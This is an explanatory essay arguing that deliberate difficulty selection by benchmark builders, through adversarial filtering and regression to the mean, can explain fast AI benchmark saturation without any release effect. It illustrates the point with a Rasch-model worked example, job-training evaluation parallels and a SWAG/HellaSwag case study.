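# Difficulty selection as an alternative explanation for fast AI benchmark saturation

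## Why fast saturation is taken as a sign that benchmarks speed progress

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, with a scoring rule. Researchers use benchmarks to compare AI models, and the score is usually the percentage of items a model gets right. Some early benchmarks took a decade or more to solve. Many recent ones are solved within months, and some researchers take this as a sign that publishing a benchmark speeds up progress on whatever it measures. Another explanation is that benchmark builders tend to choose items that current models get wrong. A score that starts low for that reason can climb quickly even if publishing the benchmark did not speed up progress.

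### Scores, ceilings and saturation

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) defines a benchmark as one or more datasets plus a metric, which a community of researchers adopts as a shared framework for comparing methods. The data always include test items and sometimes training examples. The practice dates from the 1980s, when DARPA, the US military's research agency, sponsored the Common Task Framework, under which groups working on speech recognition and machine translation tackled the same concrete problems. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), benchmarks have since grown from a tool for funding decisions into the dominant way of evaluating machine learning models.

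Interpreting a score requires knowing its floor and ceiling. The floor is the score that blind guessing earns, which is 33% on a test with three equally common answers. The ceiling is the highest score attainable in practice, which is below 100% if some of the answer keys are wrong. In *Successful language model evals*, the AI researcher Jason Wei says he stopped using the benchmark Natural Questions once OpenAI's GPT-4 had become good enough that, when the model and the answer key disagreed, the key was more likely to be wrong.

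A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so near the ceiling that it hardly separates them. Researchers have not agreed on a threshold. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, require the top five models to be statistically indistinguishable and close to the observed ceiling. If the scores are close together but not near the ceiling, they call it stagnation, since five models stuck at 20% have not solved the benchmark. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (2025) uses a simpler rule, that some model has reached 80% accuracy. For robots that handle objects, Yang, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Has Embodied AI Progressed?*, count a benchmark as saturated when the best system has at least a 50% chance of success on 90% of its tasks. These rules can date the same benchmark's saturation many months apart, so "saturated within a year" means little without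 a stated threshold.

### From short lifetimes to a causal claim

The best-known contrast comes from the opening of *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019), a paper about a language benchmark. It reports that models took around 15 years to reach near-human performance on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and about 7 years to surpass humans on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, lasted only about a year. It came out in 2018, the same year as the language model BERT, and by 2019 researchers had replaced GLUE with a harder version, SuperGLUE.

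Benchmark lifetimes have stayed short. In *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, a podcast from Epoch AI, a research group that builds benchmarks, the host says that benchmarks usually last months, and very good ones last a year or two. Yang and colleagues found that robotics benchmarks that were hard at release saturated 7 to 21 months later.

Many people in AI think that benchmarks help cause the progress they record. Nie and colleagues list them among the things that have driven AI forward. Wolfe, in *The Anatomy of an LLM Benchmark*, writes that good benchmarks have accelerated progress as well as measured it. Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside open the Center for AI Safety's *Devising ML Metrics* by stating that metrics drive the field. Wei calls good benchmarks the "objective function for AI researchers", meaning the quantity that researchers try to maximise.

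People who worry about dangerous AI often also believe that benchmarks speed progress, and they regret it. Michael Dickens called faster AI development by far the biggest drawback of benchmarking in a discussion that Guthmann (2026) began with *Is benchmarking AI capabilities positive EV?* In the same discussion, Nick Laing thought benchmarking was more likely to speed up AI slightly than to change policy in any useful way. Ajeya Cotra wrote *Survey on the acceleration risks of our new RFPs to study* when she was about to fund better measurements of language models. She told the people she surveyed that she expected the work to bring superhuman AI sooner, but that she thought the benefits outweighed this.

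How long a benchmark lasts is weaker evidence that benchmarks speed progress than it looks. MNIST, ImageNet and GLUE were all public and heavily used, so publication by itself cannot explain why MNIST lasted 15 years and GLUE about one. Either the general pace of progress differed, or the distance between the models of the day and the benchmark's bar did. The end points also differ (near-human, better than human, in need of a successor). The causal claim therefore has to rest on its four proposed mechanisms.

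A public benchmark gives scattered groups a shared target and a way to see who is ahead. Konwinski (2024), in *ai benchmarks should be like unit tests*, compares a good benchmark to the small checks that programmers run on their code, where a failure shows where to put the effort. Wei credits GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, with spurring work on reasoning in language models. Every paper on chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model is made to write out its steps, used GSM8K.

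Some benchmarks come with training examples. Nie and colleagues released about 163,000 of them alongside 3,200 test items. When they added these examples to the training data of RoBERTa, a stronger relative of BERT, its score on the new test rose from 32.8% to 53.7%. Its score on SNLI, an older test of the same skill, went from 92.7% to 92.6%. A model can therefore improve a lot on a new benchmark without improving on a similar one, although SNLI may have had little room left for improvement.

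Developers can run a benchmark on each variant of a model and keep the changes that help. Charlie Steiner argues in *Could someone who thinks capabilities benchmarks are safety work explain the basic idea...* that someone building an AI to do machine learning research would surely value a test that shows where the AI could improve. Companies do pay for such tests. OpenAI commissioned the 300 problems at the core of FrontierMath, a benchmark of advanced mathematics, as Epoch AI confirmed in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. The commission is evidence of demand, but it doesn't show how much the problems helped.

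**Publicity and investment.** A rising curve can attract money. *Measuring is not enough anymore*, a 2026 post, argues this from a graph by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The graph plots the length of the tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take people. In a January 2026 essay, two partners at the venture capital firm Sequoia described this as the one exponential curve to bet on, and the post infers that the graph probably brought in more funding. That may be true, but an investor's essay is weak evidence about where the money would have gone without the graph.

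The doubters mostly accept that these mechanisms exist but dispute their size. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, grants that better information could raise investment and help researchers choose what to work on, but he expects the effect to be modest. He argues that companies already push so hard that extra enthusiasm runs into shortages of computing power and trained people. He also argues that published results mainly inform outsiders, because people who work with the models every day already know their limits, and that recent progress came mostly from scale. He notes that chain-of-thought prompting was discovered independently several times within two months of GPT-3's release in 2020. GSM8K came out in 2021, so it cannot have prompted the idea, though it may well have helped spread it.

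Some people who replied to Steiner make a similar point about tuning. They say that the large laboratories probably have their own internal benchmarks, and that a shortage of tests is not holding them back. A commenter on *Measuring is not enough anymore* notes that METR published its graph in March 2025, too late to have influenced the models released before then. Of the 30 safety researchers who answered Cotra's survey, 25 were positive or leaned positive about funding the measurements, but they were weighing the benefits against the drawbacks, so a respondent could expect some acceleration and still approve.

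Almost all of this is argument from plausibility. Writers who believe the effect is large can cite GSM8K and those who believe it is small can cite scale, but neither group has compared how fast an ability improved before and after a benchmark for it came out. There is also some risk of getting the causation backwards. Wei observes that successful benchmarks all had a big paper that claimed a victory on them, as BERT did on GLUE. It is unclear whether the benchmarks prompted these methods or became famous because of them.

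### The rival explanation

A confound is a factor that accompanies a supposed cause and could produce the effect without it. For example, people tend to take a cold remedy on the day they feel worst, and most feel better a few days later. The remedy may have helped, but it would have seemed to help even if it did nothing, because they took it when they were likely to improve anyway.

*Difficulty selection* is any choice by a benchmark's builders that makes its difficulty depend on what models could do at the time. If builders make a benchmark slightly too hard for current models, the first scores will be low, and models will soon do well on it even if they keep improving at the same speed as before. Scores will then rise steeply after publication whether or not the benchmark sped up progress.

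Benchmark builders openly select for difficulty. *AutoBencher* (2024) lists low accuracy with existing models as one of two aims that have guided benchmark design. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that the leading models start with scores between 0.1% and 10%, and calls a benchmark already dead if they start at 80%. Hendrycks and Woodside, who hold that metrics drive the field, advise builders to concentrate on the tasks current systems do worst on and to remove whatever is already solved. They also advise builders to show that some new method makes progress on the benchmark in the paper that introduces it. A benchmark that follows both recommendations starts with a low score and evidence that the score can rise.

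Benchmark builders have good reasons to choose hard items, since a test that every model passes cannot rank them. But people can go wrong when they treat the later rise in scores as a measure of how fast models are improving. The blogger shash42 warns in *What does your benchmark actually measure?* that if builders drop the items a model happened to solve, scores on the rest can grow faster than the underlying ability, because some of the failures were partly due to chance.

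How long a benchmark lasts depends on its difficulty as well as on how fast models improve. RoboTwin 2.0, a June 2025 benchmark for two-armed robots, has tasks in tidy scenes and tasks in randomised ones. Yang and colleagues report that, by their even-chance-on-90% rule, an existing model had already saturated the tidy version on the day the benchmark was released, while the randomised version lasted 16 months. The two versions came out together and presumably shared most of their publicity, so difficulty is the obvious explanation for the gap. Builders can also try to make a benchmark last. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* reports that Ofir Press, one of the creators of the programming benchmark SWE-bench, suggests questions so hard that models could become three times better and still score zero.

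### Four ways of choosing difficulty

The simplest way to make a benchmark is to pick a task that models fail. Konwinski's favourite example is SWE-bench, which tests models on real software problems. When he wrote in May 2024, the leading entry scored 12.5%. Greg Burnham, who leads the benchmarking team at Epoch AI, has a rule of thumb for finding such tasks. If you spend half a day trying to get an AI system to do something you want and it still doesn't, you can use that task as a benchmark.

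Builders can also *filter items or answer options*. In adversarial filtering, they run a model on a pool of candidate questions or wrong answers and remove or replace the ones it handles easily. The model whose failures decide what enters the benchmark is the filter model, and the candidates before any are removed for being easy are the unfiltered pool. SWAG and HellaSwag, two tests of everyday common sense, use wrong answers filtered this way.

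A different approach is model-in-the-loop collection. People write questions while a model answers them, and the builders keep the questions it gets wrong. Adversarial NLI is the standard example.

Finally, builders can *reuse only the hard tasks from an older benchmark*. BIG-Bench Hard consists of BIG-Bench tasks on which earlier models had scored below the average human.

The selection method affects how later scores should be read. Filtering and live writing usually judge an item by the answers of one or a few models, and some of those answers are wrong by accident. A later model may not repeat the accident, so it can score higher without being more able. Picking a whole task and keeping every item in it largely avoids this problem, because lucky and unlucky answers roughly cancel over hundreds of items, though the task is still one that current models do badly on. Extraction falls in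 between, since it selects on poor results but usually on the results of whole tasks.

### Three separate questions

People often confuse three questions about a benchmark: why its first score was low, how soon models solved it, and whether its release changed the rate of progress.

How the builders made the benchmark explains its first score. The best evidence is the unfiltered pool of questions, if it still exists, because comparing the same model's scores on the pool and on the finished benchmark shows how much of the difficulty came from selection.

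Time to saturation is the easiest of the three to establish, because it requires only dates and a stated threshold, and it is the one people cite most often. But a short time would be expected whether the benchmark was easy to saturate, progress was already fast, or publishing the benchmark sped it up.

It is much harder to determine whether publication had such a *release effect*, a change in the rate of progress on an ability caused by publishing a benchmark of it. This requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise, such as the pace on the same ability before release or on a similar ability with no benchmark. The benchmark's own curve cannot provide this comparison because it starts on the day of release. Its slope also does not measure the rate of progress in a fixed unit. *AI benchmarking has a y axis problem* compares scores to funhouse mirrors, which stretch some ranges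 of ability and compress others.

Difficulty selection and a release effect can both occur, so evidence of selection weakens the argument from fast saturation but does not show that publication has no effect. If publication speeds progress through training data or tuning on the benchmark, the tested ability should improve faster than comparable untested ones. If it does so by attracting funding through publicity, many abilities would probably improve at once, and comparing tested with untested abilities would miss most of the effect.

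## How selection alone can produce a steep rise in scores

A small worked example shows how steep a rise difficulty selection alone can produce and which features of the curve it explains.

### The item response model

The example needs a rule that links a model's ability to its chance of solving an item. Designers of school and aptitude tests use item response models for this. The simplest is the Rasch model, which dates from 1960. In the form used in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026), it is

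P = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

Here P is the chance of a correct answer and e is about 2.718. P depends only on the gap between the model's ability and the item's difficulty. It is 1.8% when ability is 4 units below difficulty, 11.9% at 2 units below, 50% when the two are equal, 88.1% at 2 units above, and 98.2% at 4 units above. Each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by e.

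### A benchmark with no release effect

In this example, an unfiltered pool contains 400 items, 100 at each of the difficulties −2, 0, 2 and 4. The best available model has an ability of 0 on the day the benchmark is released. The best model's ability rises by 2 units a year both before and after release, so the example has no release effect by construction.

On release day, the builders run the best model once on every item and remove the items it gets right. On average, it solves 88 of the easiest items, 50 of the next group, 12 of the next and 2 of the hardest. That leaves about 248 items, with 12, 50, 88 and 98 from the four groups, from easiest to hardest.

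The table shows the expected scores of each year's best model on the full pool and on the kept items. Every score comes from a fresh attempt.

| | One year before release | At release | One year after | Two years after | Three years after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability of the best model | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| All 400 items | 16.0% | 37.9% | 62.1% | 84.0% | 96.5% |
| Kept items (about 248) | 5.5% | 19.2% | 44.9% | 75.6% | 94.6% |

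The table omits the filter model's score on the attempt that the builders used for filtering. That score is 0%, because the builders kept only the items that the model got wrong. If they publish it, it becomes the benchmark's first recorded score. Adversarial NLI has a recorded zero of this kind.

Someone who sees the published 0% and then a score of 44.9% a year later will conclude that models gained 45 points. On the full pool, models gained 24 points over the same year.

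### The rebound from zero

Of those 45 points, 19 involve no improvement. The filter model scores 19.2% when it is run again on the kept items, with no change in ability. The kept items include about 50 of difficulty 0, which the model solves half the time. It missed these by chance on the filtering run and will solve about 25 of them on the second, which is over half of its expected 48 correct answers.

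This is regression to the mean, the tendency of items or people picked for an extreme result to give a less extreme one when measured again. Any single result depends partly on lasting traits and partly on luck. Picking the worst results therefore selects for bad luck as well as real weakness, and the bad luck does not carry over to the next measurement. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls the variation between a model's answers to the same question "prediction noise" and distinguishes it from "data noise", which comes from the particular set of questions drawn. Prediction noise causes the rebound, and a larger benchmark will not remove the rebound because the filter selects unlucky failures however many items there are.

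A short formula gives the size of the rebound. Let s be the filter model's score on the unfiltered pool, and let r be the correlation, across items, between its results on two separate attempts. If r is 1, the model solves exactly the same items every time. If r is 0, its successes fall at random. The expected score on a second attempt at the kept items is then

rebound = (1 − r) × s

In the example, s is 37.9% and r is 0.49, which gives 19.2%. Builders can shrink the rebound by filtering on repeated attempts. If they had kept only the items that the model failed in all three attempts, about 176 would have remained, and the model would score 9% on its next attempt.

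Guessing makes the rebound larger. Suppose the items are multiple-choice with four options, and a model picks answers at random. It gets a quarter of them right, the builders delete those, and its score on the remainder is 0%. On the next run it scores 25% again. A variant of the item response model accounts for guessing by setting a minimum chance of a correct answer. With that minimum at 25% in the worked example, the filter model's second score would be 39%.

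### The same mistake in evaluations of job training

Economists ran into this problem when they studied whether government training programmes raised people's earnings. A simple before-and-after comparison of trainees' earnings can overstate the effect, because people tend to sign up when things are going badly, for example just after losing a job, and many would have recovered anyway. The fall in earnings just before enrolment is known as Ashenfelter's dip, after the economist Orley Ashenfelter, who identified it in a 1978 study.

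In *The Early History of Program Evaluation and the U.S. Department of Labor*, Ashenfelter (2014) recalls how the dip made his own estimates unreliable. His office compared the change in trainees' earnings with the change among a random sample of workers. Because the trainees' earnings had dropped sharply just before they enrolled, the estimated effect of training depended on which months he counted as "before". He concluded that the only credible solution was to assign people to training at random.

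A later experiment did so, with a control group of people who had applied for training but did not get it. *Three Essays on the Economics of Evaluating Social Programs* (Smith, 1996) reports that their average earnings returned to the pre-dip level within six months. A before-and-after comparison would have attributed that recovery to training. *The Pre-Program Earnings Dip and the Determinants of Participation* (Heckman and Smith, 1999) traces enrolment mainly to changes in whether people had a job or were looking for one, and less to their earnings.

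A recent medical trial is closer still to benchmark filtering, because it selected people based on a measurement. *Mean Reversion in Randomized Controlled Trials* (Alsan, Cawley and colleagues, 2025) studied a programme that provided food to people with diabetes. People qualified only if they had a high reading on a blood test that tracks blood sugar. Readings improved significantly in both the programme group and the control group, and the estimated effect of the programme was zero.

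The parallel is imperfect because a trainee's earnings really did fall for some months, while the filter model's recorded score fell without any drop in its ability. This makes the benchmark case easier to correct, since anyone who still has access to the filter model can run it again and use the second score as the baseline.

Smith compared trainees with two groups of similar people who did not enrol, subtracting each group's growth in earnings from that of the trainees. The estimates still tended to be too high, mainly because the comparison groups had no such recovery to subtract. Comparing a filtered benchmark with an unfiltered one in the same subject has the same weakness. The unfiltered benchmark has no recovery, so the filtered one will seem to improve faster even if the underlying ability in both is growing at the same rate.

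### The bend at release

Replacing the recorded zero with a fresh score removes the rebound, but the curve still steepens after release. The score on the kept items rises by 13.7 points in the year before release and by 25.7 in the year after. On the full pool, the two gains are almost equal, at 22.0 and 24.1 points. Testing older models on the new benchmark, a seemingly sensible check for a release effect, would therefore show progress apparently speeding up when the benchmark came out.

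A score rises fastest when a model's ability is near the difficulty of most of the items, because a 2-unit improvement then turns many failures into successes. The same improvement changes few results if the model's ability is so far below that difficulty that it still fails nearly everything, or so far above it that it was already solving nearly everything. Filtering removes most of the items that models were mastering before release and keeps those that they will master afterwards, so the steepest rise comes after release. On the kept items, the largest yearly gain is 30.7 points, in the second year.

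The speed at which a score rises is therefore the product of two quantities:

points gained per year = (points gained per unit of ability) × (units of ability gained per year)

A score curve shows only the product of the two quantities. The choice of items determines the first, which changes as models improve. Publishing a benchmark might change the second, and that would be a release effect.

The effect can hide a real slowdown. Suppose ability had grown by 2 units in the year before release and by 1.2 units, or 40% less, in the year after. The score on the kept items would still have risen by 14.1 points in the year after release, slightly more than the 13.7 points in the year before.

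This is a case of a more general problem with percentage scores. *AI benchmarking has a y axis problem*, a February 2026 post by Lizka, argues that most of them have no natural unit. A model that scores 60% solved more items than one that scores 40%, and is probably better at the task. But going from 40% to 60% is not necessarily as large an improvement as going from 20% to 40%, because the builders may have packed many items into one range of difficulty and few into another. In Lizka's example, a 20-point jump on a benchmark of 300 problems might reflect a broad advance or a single skill that unlocked 60 similar problems. A bend in the curve of scores therefore does not necessarily mean that ability began to improve at a different rate.

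Lizka is less worried about measures that estimate a real-world quantity, such as the length of the tasks that AI can complete. Another response is to estimate ability directly. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) fits an item response model, so its estimate depends on which items a language model solved as well as how many. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) fits a common scale to average scores from many benchmarks.

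These methods correct for the difficulty of the items. In the Rasch model, each additional unit of ability multiplies the odds of success on an item by the same factor, which makes "steady growth" in the worked example precise. But the units don't necessarily take the same research effort or matter equally outside the test. A claim that progress sped up therefore always needs a scale for measuring speed and a reason for choosing that scale.

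### What sets the date of saturation

Filtering changes the start of the curve a great deal but barely changes the end. If saturation means a score of 90%, the best model saturates the full pool about 2.4 years after release and the kept items after about 2.6 years, a difference of a little over three months. The gap is small because both sets contain nearly all of the hardest items, and a model needs to solve most of those to reach 90%.

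The saturation date depends much more on how far the items' difficulty exceeds current models' ability. If the builders had added 4 units to the difficulty of every item in the pool, models would reach any given score exactly two years later, because ability takes two years to grow by 4 units. They would start at 3.5% on the harder pool and reach 90% after about 4.4 years. So a benchmark with a first score of 3.5% can take well over a year longer to saturate than one with a recorded first score of 0%, if the 0% came from filtering and the 3.5% came from difficulty.

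Heavy filtering therefore explains why a benchmark's first score was so low, which made the later rise in scores look so impressive, but it cannot by itself explain why the benchmark was solved quickly.

A narrower spread of difficulty also makes scores rise faster. If all 400 items had a difficulty of exactly 1, the average in the mixed pool, the score would start at 26.9% and reach 73.1% a year later, a gain of 46 points, compared with 24 for the mixed pool. The climb from 10% to 90% would take 2.2 years instead of 3.7. Benchmark builders who aim for a uniform level, such as problems a graduate student can just about solve, will tend to get a steep curve even if they never run a model during construction. However, items that people find equally hard may not be equally hard for a model.

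### How far the assumptions hold

The example assumes that a model's attempts at an item are independent, that its ability can be described by a single number, and that this ability grows steadily. None of these assumptions is quite true of real models, and each departure from them changes the result differently.

**Independent attempts.** In the example, a model that fails an item of difficulty 0 has an even chance of solving it the next time. Real models are much more consistent across attempts. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) gave several small open models 2,000 items from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam with ten options per question, ten times each. Llama 3, a model from Meta, got 906 of them wrong every time and 524 right every time. The correlation between single attempts was 0.78 for Llama 3 and 0.96 for Qwen 3, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. With these figures, the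 rebound formula gives about 8% for Llama 3 and 2% for Qwen 3, well below the 19% in the example.

Larger commercial models can be just as repetitive. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) ran three OpenAI models (GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) ten times on 30 items from each benchmark they screened. On three widely used benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions), between 73% and 93% of the items showed no variation across runs, with each model either right all ten times or wrong all ten times. Other benchmarks showed more variation, so the rebound has to be measured separately for each benchmark.

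If failures repeat perfectly, r is 1 and the rebound disappears, but the bend gets sharper. Suppose each item has a fixed ability threshold, models above it always solve the item and models below it always fail, and the thresholds are spread so that scores on the full pool are unchanged. Scores on the kept items are then 0% both one year before release and at release, and 38.8%, 74.2% and 94.4% in the three years after. The zero at release is now a true score, and the later gains reflect real improvement. But the curve is flat until release and then rises 39 points in a year, even though ability grows at the same pace throughout.

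The Rasch model gives each language model a single ability, so a more able one has a better chance on every item. Real language models, however, have particular strengths and weaknesses. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) analysed the answers of 1,348 language models to 5,761 items from BIG-Bench Hard. Two of the models differed by only seven correct answers in total, but one was better at putting adjectives in order and the other at logical deduction.

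Filtering items with one model selects for that model's weaknesses, which can make a rival look like a breakthrough. For example, a pool might contain equal numbers of algebra and geometry items, all of difficulty 0. The filter model has an ability of 2 in algebra and −2 in geometry, and a rival has the reverse, so each scores 50% on the pool. After the items that the filter model answers correctly are removed, most of those left are geometry. The filter model scores 21% on a fresh attempt, and the rival scores 79%. If the rival comes out a month later, the leaderboard will show a jump of 58 points between two equally good models. Filtering with several models reduces this problem, provided that they don't all share the same weaknesses.

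Successive versions of one model can differ in a similar way. Llama 3.1 scored only 1.6 points higher than Llama 3 on Cacioli's items. Cacioli set aside the items that both versions always solved or always failed and sorted the rest by how often Llama 3 had solved them. Of the 454 items it had solved at most a fifth of the time, 163 became reliably easier for Llama 3.1 and none became reliably harder. Of the 187 it had solved at least four-fifths of the time, 105 became reliably harder and none became reliably easier. A benchmark made of Llama 3's failures would very probably have shown a gain larger than 1.6 points, and one made of its successes would have shown a decline. Cacioli attributes only part of this pattern to regression toward the middle, because the gains and losses also differed by subject, with Llama 3.1 getting worse at physics, for example.

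Commercial models also show a mixture of gains and losses. The average score on a set of olympiad mathematics problems rose by 7.3 points from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, but Xu and Wu found that 6% of the problems had become reliably harder for the newer model, which an increase in a single ability cannot explain.

The Rasch model also assumes that the chance of success rises equally sharply with ability on every item. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) tested this assumption on eight safety benchmarks and rejected it for all eight. Sharpness varied roughly tenfold within each benchmark. Chance affects results less on sharper items, so if every item in the worked example were twice as sharp, the rebound would fall from 19% to 11%.

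The example assumes constant growth to show that the score curve can bend without any acceleration in ability. It is not evidence that growth is actually constant. If ability had grown by 3 units in the year after release, the score on the kept items would have risen by 41 points, compared with 26 under steady growth. An acceleration caused by the benchmark's release would therefore show up in the curve, but so would one caused by a new training method or a larger computer unrelated to the benchmark. One would need to know the item difficulties and the pace of improvement before release to tell how much of a 41-point rise was due to acceleration.

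Real progress also comes in jumps, when companies release new models, and builders often take months to publish a benchmark after filtering its items. If the builders in the example had filtered their items six months before publication, the best model available at publication would already have scored 31%. The paper would still list 0% for the filter model, so six months of ordinary progress would look like a sudden jump from 0% to 31%.

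## SWAG and HellaSwag: wrong answers chosen to fool the models of the day

The builders in the worked example removed questions that a model had answered correctly. SWAG (August 2018) and its successor HellaSwag (May 2019) instead kept the questions and replaced the wrong answers. Together, the two papers report model scores before and after filtering, as well as experiments to find out why a new model solved SWAG within months.

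### The task

In a SWAG question, a model reads a video caption and the first words of the next caption, then picks the most likely of four endings. The correct ending comes from the actual next caption, and random guessing scores 25%. In one example, a woman takes a seat at a piano on stage, and the correct ending is that she nervously sets her fingers on the keys. One of the wrong endings is that she sits on a bench while her sister plays with a doll.

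Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018), in *SWAG*, needed three wrong endings for each of about 113,000 questions. They did not want people to write the endings, because people tend to word wrong answers in ways that give them away. On SNLI, an older language test, a program that looks only at which words and short phrases occur scored 67%, against a baseline of 34%. A language model can write endings without those human patterns, but it produces patterns of its own, which Zellers and colleagues devised adversarial filtering to remove.

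### Adversarial filtering step by step

1. A language model writes up to 1,023 different wrong endings for each context. The builders take nine of them as the question's provisional wrong answers.
2. The builders split the questions at random into a training part (80%) and a testing part (20%).
3. They train a classifier on the training part to tell real endings from machine-written ones.
4. The classifier scores the endings in the testing part. A wrong ending counts as easy if the classifier rates it below the real one. The builders swap up to two easy endings per question for unused ones that the classifier rates higher.
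5. They make a new random split, train again, and repeat until the classifier's accuracy stops falling, ideally near chance.
6. People check the surviving endings and take out any that are gibberish or that fit as well as the real one.

Every question eventually appears in the testing part, and the classifier never trains on the questions it is about to be tested on. The filter therefore targets clues that carry over from one question to another. The finished benchmark should stay hard even for a model that has trained on tens of thousands of other SWAG questions.

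SWAG's filter model was a committee of four small classifiers. One used the length of an ending and how predictable its words were. The others used word choice, short phrases and the order of common words. During filtering, the committee's accuracy fell from about 60% to close to chance. All four classifiers relied on style, and Zellers and colleagues warned that subtler clues probably remained.

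For the final check, each worker saw the real ending mixed with five machine-written ones and chose the best two. The real ending was among them 74% of the time. In the other cases the builders swapped in new endings and asked again, or dropped the question. Some questions did disappear, then, but because of what people thought of them. No question disappeared because a model had answered it correctly. (AFLite, a later relative of this method, does discard whole questions.)

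So SWAG has no unfiltered pool of questions to compare with the finished set. The equivalent is to compare the same questions with unfiltered wrong answers and with filtered ones, and HellaSwag later reported such a comparison.

### BERT reaches 86% in two months

Five workers, deciding by majority vote, correctly answered 88% of a sample of 100 SWAG questions. The best model Zellers and colleagues tried scored 59.2%. It combined ESIM, a network for comparing sentences, with ELMo, a language model from earlier in 2018 that supplies a representation of each word.

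*BERT* (2018), released in October, reports a score of 86.3% for BERT-Large, the larger of the model's two versions. The human score comes from only 100 questions and has a margin of error of about six points either way, so BERT-Large's score was already indistinguishable from it. SWAG was therefore saturated in about two months, whether the standard is a score indistinguishable from the human one or simply some model reaching 80%.

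The same table in *BERT* lists 78.0% for GPT, the first of OpenAI's series of language models. OpenAI had released GPT in June 2018, two months before SWAG came out, but SWAG's creators had not tested it. An existing model could therefore have closed about 19 points of the 27-point gap between SWAG's first published best score and BERT's. GPT needed SWAG's training questions to reach 78%, but SWAG's publication cannot have sped up the development of GPT itself.

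### What BERT was using

Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) asked in *HellaSwag* how BERT-Large, a model pretrained on books and Wikipedia, could do so well on video captions. *Pretraining* is the long first stage of training, on general text, and *fine-tuning* is a short second stage on examples of one task. They fine-tuned and tested BERT-Large on damaged versions of SWAG.

| Version of SWAG | BERT-Large's accuracy |
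|---|---|
| Complete questions | 86.7% |
| Context removed, endings only | 74.8% |
| Context removed, words of each ending shuffled | 60.4% |
| Blind guessing | 25% |

BERT chose the real ending three times out of four even without the context, which describes what has just happened in the video. When the words were also put in random order, it still did slightly better than the ELMo-based system had done on complete questions.

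Flaws in style don't account for all of this. Some endings are absurd whatever came before, such as riding a horse using a hose, and rejecting them takes a little common sense. SWAG deliberately kept such endings. But sorting shuffled words seems to take little common sense, so a good part of the 60.4% must come from differences in vocabulary between people and the machine that wrote the wrong endings.

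The amount of training BERT needed is further evidence of this. After training on only 64 SWAG examples, it scored above 59%, which the ELMo-based system had reached only with the whole training set. But it needed more than 16,000 examples to approach human performance. Zellers and colleagues concluded that BERT was mostly learning the quirks of the dataset, and very quickly.

HellaSwag then reran adversarial filtering with BERT-Large as the filter model. When SWAG's original language model generated the wrong endings, BERT's accuracy never fell below about 75%, however many times the procedure replaced endings. When GPT generated them, accuracy fell below 30%. The small language model behind SWAG produced text so different from human writing that BERT could nearly always find a clue. SWAG's low first score had depended on combining that weak language model with a filter too weak to detect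 the difference.

### Rebuilding the test with stronger models

For HellaSwag, GPT generated the wrong endings and BERT-Large filtered them. The questions came from ActivityNet, one of SWAG's two sources of video captions, and from the how-to website WikiHow.

On the WikiHow passages, BERT-Large's accuracy started between 70% and 90%, depending on the length of the endings. Filtering lowered it to about 35% with one-sentence endings, 40% with two-sentence endings, and 50% with three-sentence endings. The passages and correct answers stayed the same, so the drop directly measures the effect of difficulty selection. With two-sentence endings, the choice of wrong answers alone lowered BERT's accuracy by at least 30 percentage points.

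Length mattered because a longer machine-written ending has more room for detectable mistakes. If endings are too short, people cannot tell the machine's from the real ones. On the ActivityNet captions, where endings averaged 13 tokens (words or parts of words), BERT was at chance after filtering, but people managed only 60%. On WikiHow, with two-sentence endings averaging 41 tokens, BERT scored 41% and people 93.5%. If endings are too long, the filter model detects the mistakes too. Zellers and colleagues call the range in between a "Goldilocks" zone, where the text is nonsense to people but the best current models cannot distinguish it from real endings. The zone is a pure form of difficulty selection, since its upper edge depends entirely on which models exist at the time.

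Several rounds of human checking followed. Workers rejected machine-written endings that sounded realistic, new ones took their place, and the builders kept the 70,000 contexts on which workers agreed most. Human accuracy on the ActivityNet questions rose from 60% to 94%. BERT's rose too, from 25.5% to 51.7% on the finished test, so the people who made the questions fair also undid part of the filtering. (BERT also trained for longer on the finished version, which may account for some of the gain.)

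On the full test, people scored 95.6%, BERT-Large 47.3% and GPT 41.7%. The ELMo-based system that had led on SWAG with 59.2% scored 33.3%, not far above guessing.

That system's score fell mainly because HellaSwag's wrong answers were harder for models to rule out. The system had not got worse at common sense in nine months. The switch to WikiHow doesn't explain the fall either, because the system scored only 36.6% on the ActivityNet questions, which come from a source that SWAG also used. Comparing the best published score on SWAG in October 2018 with the best on HellaSwag in May 2019 would make the state of the art in "finishing sentences" appear to have dropped by 39 points.

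HellaSwag differs from the worked example in two ways. First, the 47.3% comes from a new copy of BERT-Large trained on the finished benchmark, so the later rise includes no rebound from a recorded score of zero. Second, no other model outscored the filter model at release, so the models of 2019 evidently shared the weakness that the filtering had selected for.

### Two attempts to predict how long HellaSwag would last

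After models quickly saturated SWAG, Zellers and colleagues wanted to know how HellaSwag would hold up against future models. They simulated this by using weaker models to filter the questions and a stronger one to answer them. They made several versions of the WikiHow questions, each filtered by a different model and without human checks, and tested BERT-Large on all of them.

Filtering with SWAG's small style classifiers barely lowered BERT-Large's score. BERT-Large scored 63% on questions filtered with BERT-Base, which has about a third as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and about 41% on questions filtered with BERT-Large itself.

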